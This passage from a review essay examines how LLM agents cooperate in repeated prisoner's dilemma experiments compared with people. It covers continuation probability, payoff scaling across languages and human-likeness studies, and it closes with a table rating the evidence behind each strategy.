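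Some emotional tactics can work for a machine even when people feel weaker emotions toward it. In de Melo's negotiation experiment, people conceded more to angry computer agents than to happy ones. They might have taken the anger as information about how much the agent would concede, and they could form that belief without feeling sympathy or fear.

### Do language models respond to the future?

Changing the probability of another round is a good test of whether an LLM agent cooperates for future gains, because it leaves the current round's payoffs the same.

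The older OpenAI models responded little, if at all, to changes in incentives. In an earlier version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 play each other, and neither the probability that the game would continue nor the reward made much difference. Anwar and Georgalos add that the copies cooperated at high rates, mostly through unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat. GPT-4 did not respond to the continuation probability in Akata's experiment either.

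Later models do respond to the chance that a match will end after each round, but not all in the same direction. Payne and Alloui-Cros raised that chance from 10% to 25%, and then to 75%. At 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less often after an opponent had exploited it (1.7% of the time, down from 3.4%) and after it had exploited the opponent (12.8%, down from 20.2%). At 75%, it defected.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did the opposite, becoming more forgiving at 25% and cooperating unconditionally at 75%. It had instructions to maximise its score, so future gains can't explain this.

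In the gossip experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the next round a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most models cooperated more as the weight increased, especially those that reason before answering. But in the reputation games run by Tewolde and colleagues, cooperation fell as the continuation probability rose and when the agents saw more past rounds. The claim that LLM cooperation barely responds to the prospect of future rounds is therefore accurate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but too broad for later models.

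Changing partners also weakens the link between cooperating now and gaining later. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier 100-round experiment. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, while Microsoft's Phi cooperated more when partners changed, in 50% of rounds compared with 28%. The evidence is weak because the study includes no statistical tests and the models' changing partners were copies without memory.

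### The same game in other units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten does not change the best move. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test five commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20.

In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds, with instructions to minimise their penalties. The basic penalties were the standard ones from the apology experiment: 2 each if both cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for its partner. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The models played 10,000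 games in all.

Changing the payoff units altered cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the size of the effect depended on the language. People also respond somewhat to the size of the stakes, but larger payoffs usually mean more money for them, and the models had no use for money. The result is good evidence that something other than the structure of the game influenced the models' choices.

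Strangely, when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when assigned a selfish personality than a cooperative one. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when assigned the cooperative personality.

One possible explanation is that the models sometimes mistook penalties for points to win. Cooperating would then look better for the individual whether the partner defected (10 instead of 6) or cooperated (2 instead of 0), while mutual defection would look better for the pair than mutual cooperation (6 each instead of 2). A selfish agent would therefore choose what the researchers counted as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would choose defection. Han and colleagues checked that they had recorded the moves and penalties correctly, but this does not establish that the models understood the dilemma. Claude also seemed to confuse the two options in the apology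 experiment.

The language comparison has a related flaw. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the numbers as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. The researchers kept this error from the earlier materials they reused, and treat the five versions as different prompts instead of exact translations. The contradictory instructions could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of language.

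These models may also reciprocate only weakly, because in the study their next move generally depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's.

### Matching human cooperation rates

Other researchers have asked whether language models can stand in for people in experiments. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested three small models on 121 one-round games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a version of chicken, and games in which cooperation is always the better move.

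People cooperated 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for Llama, 57% for Qwen and 72% for Mistral. Llama's and Qwen's averages were about equally close to people's, but across the individual games Llama's choices resembled people's, while Qwen's stayed close to what game theory recommends for a self-interested player.

Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they simply asked for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. It showed the human pattern only after they guided it through several steps of reasoning and used Qwen to filter out answers with logical errors. People received no such guidance, and their answers weren't filtered this way. The procedure may have revealed a pattern already in the model or helped to create one.

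Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, studied individual behavior as well as averages. They placed LLM agents in the same networks as human participants in an earlier experiment, where each player played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbors. They chose a version of Llama 4 because its results were the closest to the human results among nine models. Like people, its agents cooperated less and less over the early rounds and then settled at a stable rate.

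The agents varied much less than the people did. In the grid network, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbors' previous moves. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones, but it did not correct this difference in how they responded to neighbors.

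Similar behavior does not establish a similar motive, because many combinations of individual rules produce the same average behavior, and several motives can produce the same rule. Someone who would feel guilty about defecting, someone who wants future gains, and an agent that repeats a familiar pattern may all cooperate for nine rounds. Their behavior may differ only when the tenth round is the last, when the partner turns out to be a machine, or when the payoffs appear in different units.

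### Does the motive matter for prediction?

Motives may not matter for some predictions. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder use a simple model of how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that experience and payoffs affect only the first move of each game, and that every later move depends only on the outcome of the previous round. The model leaves out guilt and anger, but it predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret.

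In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) found correlations above 0.8 between the cooperation rates of Q-learning programs and those of people under similar conditions. Someone who only wants to know whether a longer relationship will increase cooperation could learn that by studying either the programs or people.

But the programs' behavior can correlate highly with people's and still predict it poorly. Across the twelve combinations in the table above, the correlation between people and programs is about 0.87. Yet with δ at 0.75 and R at 40, people cooperated in 60% of rounds and the programs almost never did. The programs would also poorly predict what people do after a defection, because their strategies differ from people's.

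Motives matter most when a prediction covers conditions that nobody has tested. If guilt sustains cooperation, replacing a person with an AI could weaken cooperation even though the payoffs stay the same. If future gains sustain it, the replacement should have less effect and a known last round should have more. To test their models in new conditions, Cera Palatsi and colleagues have published predictions for games that people have not yet played.

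The final table rates the evidence that each kind of requirement affects a strategy's success. "Strong" means researchers isolated the requirement and found a clear effect. "Moderate" means the evidence is mixed, comes mainly from simulations, or covers few settings. "Weak" means the evidence is only suggestive, and "none" means there is no direct test.

| Strategy | Payoffs and memory | Beliefs about the partner | Feelings | Patterns from human text (LLM agents) |
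|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Strong: learning programs develop it, and people respond to the same incentives | Strong: people treat the same moves differently when they think a bot made them | Weak: people cooperate a little even where it cannot pay | Moderate: cooperation changes with units and language |
| Deterrence | Moderate: sanctions removed most of the profit from cheating in Diplomacy | Moderate: sanctions worked differently on people who thought their partners were machines | Weak: larger possible losses had uneven effects | Weak: wording changed how often models recommended nuclear options |
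| Unconditional cooperation | Strong: exploiting it pays, and many people do | Moderate: people often defect when they expect kindness | Moderate: guilt and exploitation differ between the United States and Japan | Weak: some models cooperate even with little or no future to protect |
| GRIT | Weak: generosity with temporary penalties raised group earnings | Weak: notes about intentions increased cooperation | None | Weak: a written GRIT instruction made little difference |
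| Reformed sinner | Weak: people's cooperation recovered only partly | Moderate: people and GPT-4 forgave more when they knew that players make mistakes | Weak: saving face made some people readier to return to cooperation | Weak: some models apologised even when they were the victims |
| Indirect reciprocity | Moderate: it is stable among simulated learners | Moderate: disagreement about reputations destroyed cooperation in simulations | None | Moderate: models' judgments varied with names and the kind of help |
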